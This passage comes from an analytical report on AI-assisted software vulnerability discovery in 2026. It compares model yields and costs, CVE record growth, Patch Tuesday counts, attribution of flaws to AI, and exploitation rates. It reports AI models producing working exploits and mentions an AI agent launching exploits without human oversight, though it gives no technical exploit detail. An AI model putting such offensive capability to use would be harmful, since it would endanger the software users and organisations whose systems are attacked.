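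The difference becomes clear only for flaws that the old model has little or no chance of finding on any realistic budget. If the program had ten more flaws of that kind, the old model would still find 27 flaws in 1,000 runs.

Fuzzing data suggest that real flaws vary widely in how easy they are to find. *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Black-Box Mutational Fuzzing* (2016) covers 60,000 fuzzing runs that produced 4,000 crashes from 363 bugs, and describes a long tail of bugs that are very unlikely to be found.

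The software around the model, usually called a harness, complicates the comparison because a better harness can raise p without any change to the model. The harness selects which files to search, lets the model run tests and filters the results.

### Comparing one model with another

Anthropic's most quoted evidence for a better model comes from Firefox. In early 2026, its researchers spent two weeks searching the browser with Opus 4.6 and found 22 vulnerabilities, as Anthropic reported in March. Mozilla later found 271 with Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many. The number Mozilla rated as high severity rose about thirteenfold, from 14 to 180, so minor bugs don't explain the increase.

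But the two searches differed in much more than the model. In the first, outsiders scanned nearly 6,000 files, starting with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. In the second, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system, spread the work over many machines and improved the instructions with help from the engineers who were fixing the bugs. Mozilla credits both the models and its own techniques. It had already found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities when it ran the harness with Opus 4.6.

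Mozilla's breakdown of its April fixes comes a little closer to a fair comparison. Besides the 271, it fixed 111 bugs that its own staff had found, roughly a third of them with Mythos Preview and another third with other models in the same harness. That brings the total for Mythos Preview to about 308, compared with about 37 for the other models, but Mozilla didn't publish how many runs each model had. The order of the searches also affects the comparison, because Mozilla had already fixed the bugs Opus 4.6 found before Mythos Preview searched.

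Anthropic's regular test on about 7,000 open-source entry points gives each model one run per entry point, so the code and the number of attempts are the same for every model. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the bottom two steps of the severity scale, compared with about 250 to 275 each for Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The two older models each reached the third step once, and only Mythos Preview took full control of a program, which it did ten times.

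With equal attempts, the newer model produced a little over twice as many simple crashes, a much smaller difference than the Firefox comparison would suggest. The test may understate the difference because it records only the worst crash at each entry point and misses any second flaw there. It may also overstate the difference because a run of Mythos Preview costs more. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* puts the model's price at several times that of Opus 4.6. If a run cost three times as much, the same money would have bought three Opus runs at every entry point, which might have closed much of the gap in simple crashes. The extra runs probably wouldn't have produced ten takeovers, since Opus 4.6 managed none in about 7,000 attempts.

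The gap is widest in building exploits. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

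Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and several start by describing the flaw to it. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that still leaves the best models much room to improve their scores. Skill at exploiting flaws still affects the count of confirmed flaws, because a working demonstration helps filter out false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that much of Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery comes from filtering out false alarms this way and from ranking findings better.

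### How much searching people paid for

Anthropic says several of its partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast. But they received a new model, tools and a share of up to $100 million in usage credits at about the same time. Their earlier rate reflects whatever people and tools they had been paying for themselves.

Epoch AI found the same problem in public records. It counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the model's release and the credits, and Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage on a fixed budget was unclear. A comparison with similar organisations that had received credits for an older model would have helped separate the two effects.

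Chrome provides a partial check, because Google attributes its surge in security fixes to a different model, Gemini, which it built a harness around in early 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome 149 and 150 contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. The average per version rose at least elevenfold, from fewer than 47 to 536.

So a large software maker could get a tenfold increase without relying on Mythos Preview. Spending may not have been the only cause, because Gemini had improved too. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, on risky parts of Firefox, but gave up on scaling the work because the models raised too many false alarms. The big change came when models could write and run tests to check their own guesses. Better detection was probably a large part of the rise, but it didn't begin with Mythos Preview, and several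 developers' models had it by early 2026.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, the company whose scanner found six more flaws in curl, argued in April that even small, cheap models could do much of what Anthropic had demonstrated. Fort, its founder, gave eight models the code behind two of Anthropic's best-known examples. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), spotted the FreeBSD buffer overflow. One model worked out the whole OpenBSD crash, and another worked out part of it.

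Fort gave the models the vulnerable function for each flaw, so they didn't have to search for it. He often added a hint, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. He acknowledges that this makes the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone, but argues that a good harness would narrow the search in much the same way.

A later check weakened the FreeBSD result. Fort gave six of the models the corrected version of the function three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that calls every function vulnerable will find every real flaw, but its reports won't help anyone tell vulnerable code from safe code.

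Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another company that sells code scanning, describes a harder test. Its researchers gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per file. None of the 40 attempts on OpenBSD fully explained the flaw, and none of the 40 on FreeBSD did either, although GPT-5.4 came close twice. The models did much better when the researchers gave them only the relevant function.

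Eight misses are poor evidence that a model can't find a flaw. A model with a 1% chance of finding it per run would miss it eight times in a row 92% of the time, and Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, so that model had some chance of finding it, at least when somebody already knew there was something to find. Vidoc also reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw but got only part of the answer on flaws in FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, an encryption library.

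Semgrep also found that the models had different strengths. When given whole files, the Chinese model Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right OpenBSD function in all eight attempts, while Opus 4.6 never did. On FreeBSD, Opus pointed to the right function seven times and Qwen once. A team could therefore find more flaws by using several models, even if no model was better overall.

The May scan of curl led to only one confirmed vulnerability, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find there. That is plausible, but the result is weak evidence about software that nobody had searched so heavily.

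### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues published some of the few detailed cost figures. Their roughly one thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, an average of under $20 each. The run that found the remote crash cost less than $50. They point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed.

The search that found the crash cost up to $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 altogether, each cost about $500, including the failed runs but not the time people spent checking the findings. If the crash had been the only useful result, it would have cost up to 400 times the price of the run that found it. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

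Anthropic estimated that exploiting a vulnerability cost about ten times as much as finding it. It spent about $4,000 trying to exploit Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6 and succeeded twice, or about $2,000 per success. Both exploits worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections removed.

Scanning a lot of code is expensive even when each file is cheap to scan. Vidoc Security paid less than $30 per file. At that price, scanning the nearly 6,000 Firefox files that Anthropic scanned could cost up to $180,000 if each were scanned once. In *From Finding to Fixing*, written for Google, Kilian and Ingram (2026) say that continuous scanning with the most capable models is too expensive for most open-source projects. The $100 million in Glasswing credits would pay for about five million runs at the OpenBSD price.

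AI search is clearly much cheaper than hiring human experts. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Project Glasswing, estimated that the leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But the figures above come from separate searches of different software, so they don't measure how much the price of AI search fell during 2026.

### Why old flaws need not be deep

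Announcements often mention how long a flaw went unnoticed. The OpenBSD crash bug was 27 years old, the FFmpeg flaw 16, and one of the Firefox bugs 20. SecurityWeek reports that Google's harness found a 13-year-old flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

A flaw can survive for decades because it is hard to recognise or because hardly anyone looks at the code. The FreeBSD overflow was 17 years old, but any competent reviewer could have spotted it, and AISLE's small models did when shown the right function. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to spot because it depended on two mistakes together.

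FFmpeg's flaw went undetected through a huge amount of automatic testing because only a video with a frame divided into 65,536 pieces would trigger it. A normal frame has only a handful, so a fuzzer that makes random changes to ordinary videos has almost no chance of building such a file. Someone reading the code could find the flaw more easily, by noticing that the program stored the piece number in a space too small for it.

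In other cases, testing never reached the flawed code. SC Media describes a flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for 20 years, despite hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. Fuzzers need a small program called a fuzz target, which passes their input to a particular piece of code. In 2024 Google used a language model to write new targets, and ordinary fuzzing then found the flaw. So a flaw's age mainly shows that nobody had searched for it well enough.

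### What happened with fuzzing

Large counts also followed Google's launch of OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, in December 2016. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that the service had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. It was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day.

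By 2020, according to Böhme and Falk, Google was using more than 25,000 machines to fuzz its own software and open-source projects, and had found about 11,000 bugs in over 160 of the open-source projects. The number of bugs had grown elevenfold. The number of projects had grown by a factor of about 3.4, and the average number of bugs per project had risen from roughly 21 to 69, a factor of about 3.2, over several more years. Adding projects therefore contributed at least as much to the increase as continued searching. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that by November 2024 OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities. The 26 vulnerabilities in the headline were found using new targets written by a language model.

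Böhme and Falk studied how adding machines affects fuzzing. They used data from fuzzing almost 300 programs, collected over more than four years of processor time, to calculate what would have happened if the fuzzers had run faster. Twice as many machines could find the same known flaws in half the time. With 512 machines, a search that took one machine nearly six hours would take less than a minute. But finding each additional flaw within the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it.

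The 40-flaw example follows the same pattern, yielding about eight flaws after 10 runs, 17 after 100 and 27 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in spending adds about ten flaws, because the easy ones have already been found and the next group is ten times harder to find.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequence with a hypothetical case in which Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It rents 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five more critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

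The result applies to a fuzzer that doesn't improve. Language models may follow a similar curve, since repeated runs of one model also tend to find the easy flaws first. But a new model or harness can start a new curve, and the 26 flaws found with new fuzz targets are a small example. Progress can be surprising even when the search doesn't change. In Böhme and Falk's data, the amount of code that a fuzzer reached in the program libxml2 unexpectedly rose late in the search.

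### Are the yields falling yet?

The number of fixes in Chrome may be declining. Versions 149 and 150 averaged 536 fixes, the next release had 370, and Google (2026) lists 327 for Chrome 152 in August, still about seven times the average for earlier versions. But the number of fixes depends on how quickly engineers can write and test patches, and each version adds new code that may contain new bugs. The drop could as easily come from a shrinking backlog of repairs as from a shortage of flaws.

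Mozilla wrote in May that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Anthropic's open-source total was still growing quickly in the autumn, but a total that covers many projects and several models can keep growing even if each model has found nearly all the bugs it can in the projects it searched first.

A better test is how often repeated runs find new flaws. The Good–Turing estimate of this rate is the number of flaws found exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs on one project produced 40 such flaws, the next run should find about 0.04 new ones, or one every 25 runs. If nearly every flaw had already turned up several times, that model would be close to its limit on that project. Developers could easily publish both numbers, but readers can't calculate the rate when developers remove duplicates and release only a total.

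### An experiment with a fixed budget

To separate better detection from cheaper search, researchers could choose 50 projects at random and freeze the current version of each. Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and a few newer or smaller models would then search the same code with the same harness and no hints. The researchers would use current code because a newer model may have learned about older flaws during training. Nobody would fix any flaws until every model had finished, so that all the models had the same flaws to find.

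Each model would first get the same number of runs and then the same amount of money. The older models would then get ten times as much money, and perhaps a hundred times as much. Reviewers would combine all the findings, remove duplicates and judge each flaw without knowing which model had found it. Each model would need many runs because what a run finds depends so much on luck. If a model misses a flaw in all of 1,000 runs on the relevant code, its chance of finding that flaw in a single run is probably below 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%.

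If the older models matched the newer ones when given the larger budgets, the newer models would mainly have made search cheaper. If the older models still missed some serious flaws at a hundred times the cost, that would be strong evidence that the newer models had a new ability. Both results could easily appear in the same experiment, with the older models finding simple overflows but missing flaws like the OpenBSD crash.

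At $20 a run, 1,000 runs on each of the 50 projects would cost $1 million per model, or 1% of the maximum credits for Project Glasswing. The larger budgets and the human reviewers would add much to that cost.

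## What public vulnerability records show

Public vulnerability records are much easier to gather evidence from than a controlled experiment, because anyone can count them. The counts rose steeply in 2026. Numbering authorities had assigned about 95,000 CVE identifiers that year by 10 November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports a total of 48,185 for all of 2025.

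Other counts differ somewhat, but they also show the total roughly doubling from 2025 to 2026. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports 84,000 vulnerabilities by early November, compared with about 45,000 for 2025. VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Some counts may include identifiers that authorities reserved or later rejected.

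### How the forecasts did

FIRST, which owns CVSS, also forecasts the number of CVE records. In February its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By June FIRST expected about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). In September ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) cited a forecast of 96,000.

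VulnCheck's count passed all three figures with six weeks of the year left but was still inside February's very wide interval. It may exceed that interval by the end of the year. IBTimes Australia's *Patchpocalypse* (2026) reports that October alone added nearly 17,500 records. Six more weeks at that pace would bring the year's total to about 126,000, while half that pace would bring it to about 113,000.

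The rise came later in the year than some early analyses suggest. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that publications from January to April were 46% above FIRST's forecast. But Gamblin used an annual forecast of 43,757, not the median of 59,427 reported in February. Authorities published 20,293 records in those four months, only 2% more than a third of that median (about 19,800). Gamblin's own forecast for the rest of the year assumed that publishing habits would stay the same.

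| Month | Gamblin's forecast in May | Records published |
|---|---|---|
| July | 5,761 | 9,919 |
| August | 5,499 | 10,740 |
| October | 5,784 | Nearly 17,500 |

The July figure comes from Dror Poleg's chart of the National Vulnerability Database, and the August figure from Google's threat intelligence group, as reported in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

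### Microsoft's monthly fixes

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. It averaged about 100 fixes a month in 2025. In 2026 it released 173 in April and at least 137 in May, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026). The number reached nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October, then fell to nearly 1,100 in November. October's release alone exceeded the 1,261 flaws Microsoft fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

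Published counts differ even for a single release. Microsoft's release notes for November list 1,094 of its own flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) gives the higher figure of 1,235 and calls it a record, although the magazine had reported 1,411 for October. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) suggests a likely reason for the higher November count. Microsoft also republished 165 records for other companies' software, and including most of those would give a total near 1,235.

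Browser flaws affect the counts more. Microsoft's Edge browser uses Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. By June's Patch Tuesday, Microsoft had patched 360 browser flaws that month, in addition to the 200 flaws in the main count, according to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026). Microsoft stopped listing Chromium flaws in its security guide because there were so many. Anyone counting entries in that guide would see browser flaws disappear even though Microsoft was fixing far more of them.

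Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) attributed the company's larger releases to several years of growth in reports, better automation, and wider use of AI by its own engineers and by outsiders. Microsoft wrote that no single model was responsible, and that AI models were finding more flaws, mostly of familiar kinds, in code it had already studied closely. It also wrote that it had not changed its "bug bar", the standard it uses to decide which flaws need a fix. A lower bar would have raised the count even if searching had not improved. But the note came before the releases of a thousand or more, and Microsoft wrote that it might change the standard later.

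Other large software makers had similar increases. NDTV reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for Chrome on computers from January to October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Oracle's total rose from 1,379 to 3,561, and Microsoft's from 1,209 to 4,265. Together the three companies released about 8,650 more fixes than in 2025, while the total number of CVE records NDTV reports grew by about 39,000. Even if every fix had its own record, the three companies would account for less than a quarter of the growth in records.

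### Why a record is not a discovery

More than 500 organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). If one of them changes how it works, the global total can shift. Gamblin found that GitHub published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. Much of that increase came from GitHub giving CVE numbers to advisories it had already published, so those flaws were not new discoveries. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other authority has claimed, went from 26 records to 837.

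This sort of cataloguing probably explains little of the autumn increase. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck together to publish about 10,800 records from May to December, or 1,350 a month. October's total was about 13,000 higher than a year earlier, so at that rate the two would account for at most about a tenth of the difference.

Administrative changes can also make the total fall. Gooding (2025) reports in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs* that there were 25% fewer new records in November 2025 than a year earlier. One reason was that Patchstack, a security company that publishes many records for WordPress plugins, had slowed down during an internal migration. Comparing November 2026 with that month will therefore make any rise look larger than it was.

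Authorities also set very different thresholds for assigning CVE numbers. The Linux kernel's team assigns one to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because it often can't tell whether someone could exploit the bug. The team published 1,022 records from January to April. Mozilla used only three records for its 271 Firefox bugs.

A company that acts as its own authority can also refuse to give a flaw a CVE number. The researcher Quentin Kaiser found a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software that lets an attacker near a building take over some routers without knowing the password. He estimates that more than 1.5 million devices in Belgium alone are vulnerable. Hackaday (2026) reports that Broadcom refused to assign the flaw a CVE number. CERT/CC, an American centre that helps coordinate disclosure, closed Kaiser's case the day it opened because Broadcom is its own authority.

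One company's judgement can also seem to change over time. The security company Bitdefender found that installing a malformed Android app could make a phone crash repeatedly, usually until the owner erased the phone. According to Hackaday, Google closed the report as not a security issue, though Bitdefender points out that Google treated a similar bug as a security issue in 2016.

Many flaws in online services never get a public record. Google's threat intelligence group says large cloud providers routinely fix AI-found flaws in their own systems without requesting CVE numbers. Customers don't have to install these fixes, so a public record would be less useful to them, but without one, researchers lose evidence that the flaw was found.

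The rules may soon change again. CISA wants to move the CVE Program from a "growth era" to a "quality era" that emphasizes complete and accurate records. In December, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained the power to recruit and oversee European authorities that issue CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. The number of records could fall because of stricter standards or rise as more authorities issue them.

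### Which records to credit to AI

By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 of the year's 93,450 CVE records, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. To compile the count, Garrity searches CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger, then checks advisories by hand for anything he missed. His count is nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard, but he can only trace a flaw if public evidence links it to Anthropic.

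Project Glasswing's partners often have no reason to leave such evidence when they find flaws in their own products. They had reported more than ten thousand severe flaws by May. If each had its own public record, these flaws would make up more than a tenth of the year's total. Many may have no record, or share one with other flaws, so the true proportion is unknown. Epoch AI's study of 21 participating organisations includes some of their records, but it can't show which model found each flaw.

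Disclosures by Microsoft, one of the partners, show how little credit lines reveal about AI's role in finding flaws. In April, Microsoft credited one flaw to an Anthropic researcher using Claude, and told CRN that the release didn't reflect a significant increase in AI discoveries (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*). In May, it disclosed that MDASH, an internal system that uses several AI models, had found 16 of that month's flaws. It also credited several critical flaws to its internal WARP team, and Rapid7 could only speculate in *Patch Tuesday May 2026* (2026) about how much that team knew about AI-powered research. Some of the 5,100 flaws that Microsoft has fixed this year may well have been found by Claude without appearing among the 442.

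Even a full account of a discovery may not settle whether the researcher or the AI deserves the credit. Ryan Austin of the security company Calif used a generally available AI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. According to Hackaday, he succeeded only because he knew the 20-year history of similar PHP bugs well enough to tell the model where to look.

The 442 records therefore cover only part of the programme's output. They also leave out flaws that maintainers haven't yet fixed or published, and those that have only a GitHub advisory. The count doesn't measure the programme's impact either, because it gives every flaw equal weight and doesn't reflect how soon, if ever, someone else would have found each one.

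In *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026), Sonatype, which sells software security tools, proposed a test of Anthropic's April claim to have found thousands of severe flaws. Sonatype reasoned that if the claim was accurate, Anthropic's disclosure deadlines would force the number of confirmed CVE records to rise about fifty-fold by early September, and that a smaller rise would mean the claim was inflated. VulnCheck's count rose only about eleven-fold, from the 40 that Gamblin cited in May to 442 in November.

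The shortfall is some evidence against a simple reading of the claim, but the test is too strict. The deadline starts when Anthropic reports a flaw, not when it finds one, and by late May it had reported only 1,596. The claim also covered flaws in major operating systems and browsers, whose makers may credit their own staff.

Estimates for AI as a whole vary even more. Gamblin put AI-discovered flaws at less than 1% of records through April. NDTV reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, probably about 3% of the records published in that period. By November, Josh Bressers, who also works for VulnCheck, was telling reporters that AI research accounted for most of what the company was seeing.

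Bressers could be right even though few records credit AI. At 2025's pace, authorities would have published about 42,000 records by mid-November. The other roughly 58,000 include AI discoveries and old advisories that were given new numbers. For AI to have helped with more than half of all 100,000 records, it would have to account for most of the extra records or have helped with many discoveries that people would have made anyway. Both are plausible, but the credits don't show whether either happened.

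### Three per cent of all critical flaws

*AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2 November 2026) quotes a social media comment claiming that 3% of all "critical" security bugs in recorded history "have been found in the last month". Schneier's reply begins "Yes." The comment, as quoted, includes no source.

Checking the claim requires the number of critical flaws found in October and the number ever recorded, both from the same database and using the same definition of critical. Nobody has a full list of discovery dates, so the comparison has to rely on published records. Using one definition is also difficult because CVSS had no official critical level before version 3 in 2015, and Microsoft uses its own scale, on which only 63 of November's flaws were critical.

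A rough check is still possible. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, counted 54,012 records with a score of 9.0 or higher among 400,837. Three per cent of 54,012 is about 1,620. The security company Kaspersky counted about 5,000 critical flaws from July to September, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026). That gives:

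5,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 1,667 a month

1,667 ÷ 54,012 ≈ 3.1%

The figures match more closely than their sources would lead us to expect, because Kaspersky also draws on GitHub advisories and a Russian government database. October also had many more records. If 13.5% of its 17,500 records were critical, the same share as in Heaton's data, October would account for about 4% of all critical flaws recorded by the end of the month. But Trend Micro reports that the critical share has roughly halved as the total has grown, which would lower that to about 2%. So 3% is a reasonable estimate of the share of critical flaws published in October, though people may have found many of those flaws months earlier.

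The comment is less clear in its prediction that the current pace will add "another ~100,000 bugs this year alone", or about 26% of the all-time total. If that means 100,000 in the whole of 2026, it was slightly too low, since VulnCheck's count passed that number two weeks later. Heaton's total would be around 340,000 without this year's records, so 100,000 more would add nearly 30% rather than 26%. If the comment means 100,000 more in November and December, authorities would have to publish almost three times as many records in each of those months as they did in October.

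Recent months always make up a large share of a fast-growing total, so three per cent in one month is less unusual than it sounds, even for a catalogue that began in 1999. Kaspersky's figures imply about 670 critical flaws a month in the third quarter of 2025, which is 1.2% of Heaton's total and would have been a larger share of the smaller total at the time.

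## How many of the flaws attackers use

Attackers use very few of the flaws that reach the public record. Hackaday reports that by early November, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws included only about 200 of the year's roughly 95,000 CVE identifiers. Of the nearly 1,100 flaws Microsoft fixed that month, Hackaday lists only one, in Outlook, that attackers were already using. The count of severe flaws could therefore double without any increase in attacks. To judge the danger, it helps to know whether attackers use AI-found flaws more or less often than other flaws.

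### Two small samples

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, tried to measure how many AI-found flaws attackers use. He merged his own list of CVE records credited to Anthropic with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries, then checked which of the flaws were in VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. VulnCheck itself saw four of the 14 used against its "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it monitors for attacks. The affected products included Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing system Ghost.

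In November, VulnCheck reported that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws it had by then traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%. That is about a third of the earlier rate, but it rests on only two cases. For a small proportion p in a sample of n, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Sample | Exploited | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
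| AI-assisted discoveries, first half of 2026 | 14 of 1,061 | 1.32% | 0.79% to 2.20% |
| Credited to Anthropic, by November | 2 of 442 | 0.45% | 0.12% to 1.63% |

The intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't show that the rates are compatible. Pooling the samples allows a more direct check. Together they contain 1,503 flaws, 16 of them exploited. If those 16 were distributed at random, the Anthropic group would contain 4.7 of them on average, and two or fewer about 11% of the time. So the data don't show that the two rates differ. The samples also share some records, because the 1,061 already included Anthropic's earlier ones.

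Garrity compares the 1.3% with a general rate of 1.4%. To get that rate, he divided the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVE records published in that period, which must have been about 35,000. But 148 of the 495 were more than a year old, while the AI-found flaws are mostly recent. Without those 148, the general rate is about 1.0%. Attackers might therefore use AI-found flaws anywhere from slightly less often than other recent flaws to about twice as often. Even a real difference might come more from the products than from AI, since developers have had their models search widely used software.

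### Why the lists disagree

The general rate also depends on who keeps the list. CISA (2025) describes the flaws it lists as a risk to "the federal enterprise", meaning US government agencies. VulnCheck's list is broader. In the first half of 2026, the first reports of attacks on its listed flaws came from 79 sources. A third of those flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of these were in WordPress plugins. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its listed flaws against its canaries, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

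Figures from SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026), VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) show how far apart the lists are:

| List | Period | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | 2025 | 245 |
| VulnCheck | 2025 | 884 |
| CISA, as counted by Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 82 |
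| Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 239 |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 | 495 |

Flashpoint and VulnCheck both sell this kind of data, so they have a reason to advertise longer lists than the government's. A longer list may also be based on weaker evidence. An attack on a decoy machine shows that somebody tried to use a flaw, but not that any real victim was vulnerable. *KEV catalogs*, a comparison page from the European vulnerability-numbering project GCVE, includes a list of 2,804 flaws from the company Previdian. An earlier version of the page gave just 32 for the EU's cybersecurity agency.

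Nearly all of the difference between the 1.3% from VulnCheck's list and the 0.2% from CISA's comes from using different lists. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that AI-found flaws are six times as likely to be used in attacks.

### Predicting attacks

Lists of exploited flaws cover only past attacks. FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Unlike CVSS, EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will try to use a particular flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates the scores from past attacks and information such as the type of product and whether anyone has published an exploit.

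EPSS scores are easy to misread because people often quote them as percentiles. Greenbone (2026), a security company, lists a Windows flaw nicknamed Certighost with a CVSS score of 8.8 and an EPSS score at or above the 77th percentile. A flaw at exactly the 77th percentile ranks below 23% of all scored flaws, or about 92,000 in a catalogue of about 400,000. That is far more than attackers are known to have used. The estimated probability that attackers will use Certighost could therefore still be very small.

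The probabilities are more useful for judging a large count, because their sum is the number of flaws attackers are expected to use. If 400 new flaws each had a 0.5% chance of attack in the next month, that sum would be two. A developer could publish this sum next to its total count. But EPSS only scores flaws with CVE records, which excludes most of Anthropic's candidates. It is also trained on past attacks, so its scores may be slow to change if AI makes exploits much easier to write.

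### What a low rate can mean

Attackers may have no use for most of these flaws, because an attacker needs only one reliable way in and will usually choose an easy one. Java4Shell, a memory flaw, could let outsiders run code on some Java servers, but Help Net Security's *Week in review* describes the attack as tricky and dependent on particular processors. By contrast, OpenSSH on some Linux systems accepted any long enough password for accounts that shouldn't accept passwords at all. Attackers were using that flaw within about a week of the first reports, according to Hackaday.

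Attackers usually don't use ready-made exploits. Flashpoint collected 21,667 vulnerability disclosures in the first half of 2026 and found public or working exploit code for 19% of them, or about 4,100. Its list of flaws under attack had 239 entries. Some of the public code may not work, because AI has made it easy to produce exploits that only look convincing. Hundreds of useless exploits appeared after the makers of PHP patched two flaws in October, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026).

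The rate may also be low because defenders fix some flaws before attackers can use them. In 2025 Google's analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but couldn't identify it. Google's AI agent Big Sleep then found the flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and the maintainers fixed it before anyone attacked, according to TechRepublic's *AI Beats Hackers to a Zero-Day Cybersecurity Discovery, Twice*. This flaw counts as found by AI but not as exploited, the same as a harmless flaw would.

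Some attacks go undetected for a long time. A group suspected of spying for China used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual machines, for more than two months before the software's maker released a fix. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that its count of such attacks may be incomplete. A flaw that spies use against a few chosen targets is much less likely to end up on a list than one that criminals scan the whole internet for.

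Finally, many of the records are too new to judge. In the first half of 2026, attackers began exploiting about 39% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list within a month of publication, and the rest later. If all 442 Anthropic flaws were a month old and followed that pattern, the number exploited would eventually rise from two to about five, or 1.2%. Age alone could explain most of the gap between the two samples. This is only a rough estimate, because the 442 flaws vary in age.

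Attackers can do a lot of harm even if they use only a small share of flaws, because a single flaw can be enough for hundreds of break-ins. In Verizon's latest annual study, attackers got in through exploited flaws in 31% of data breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).
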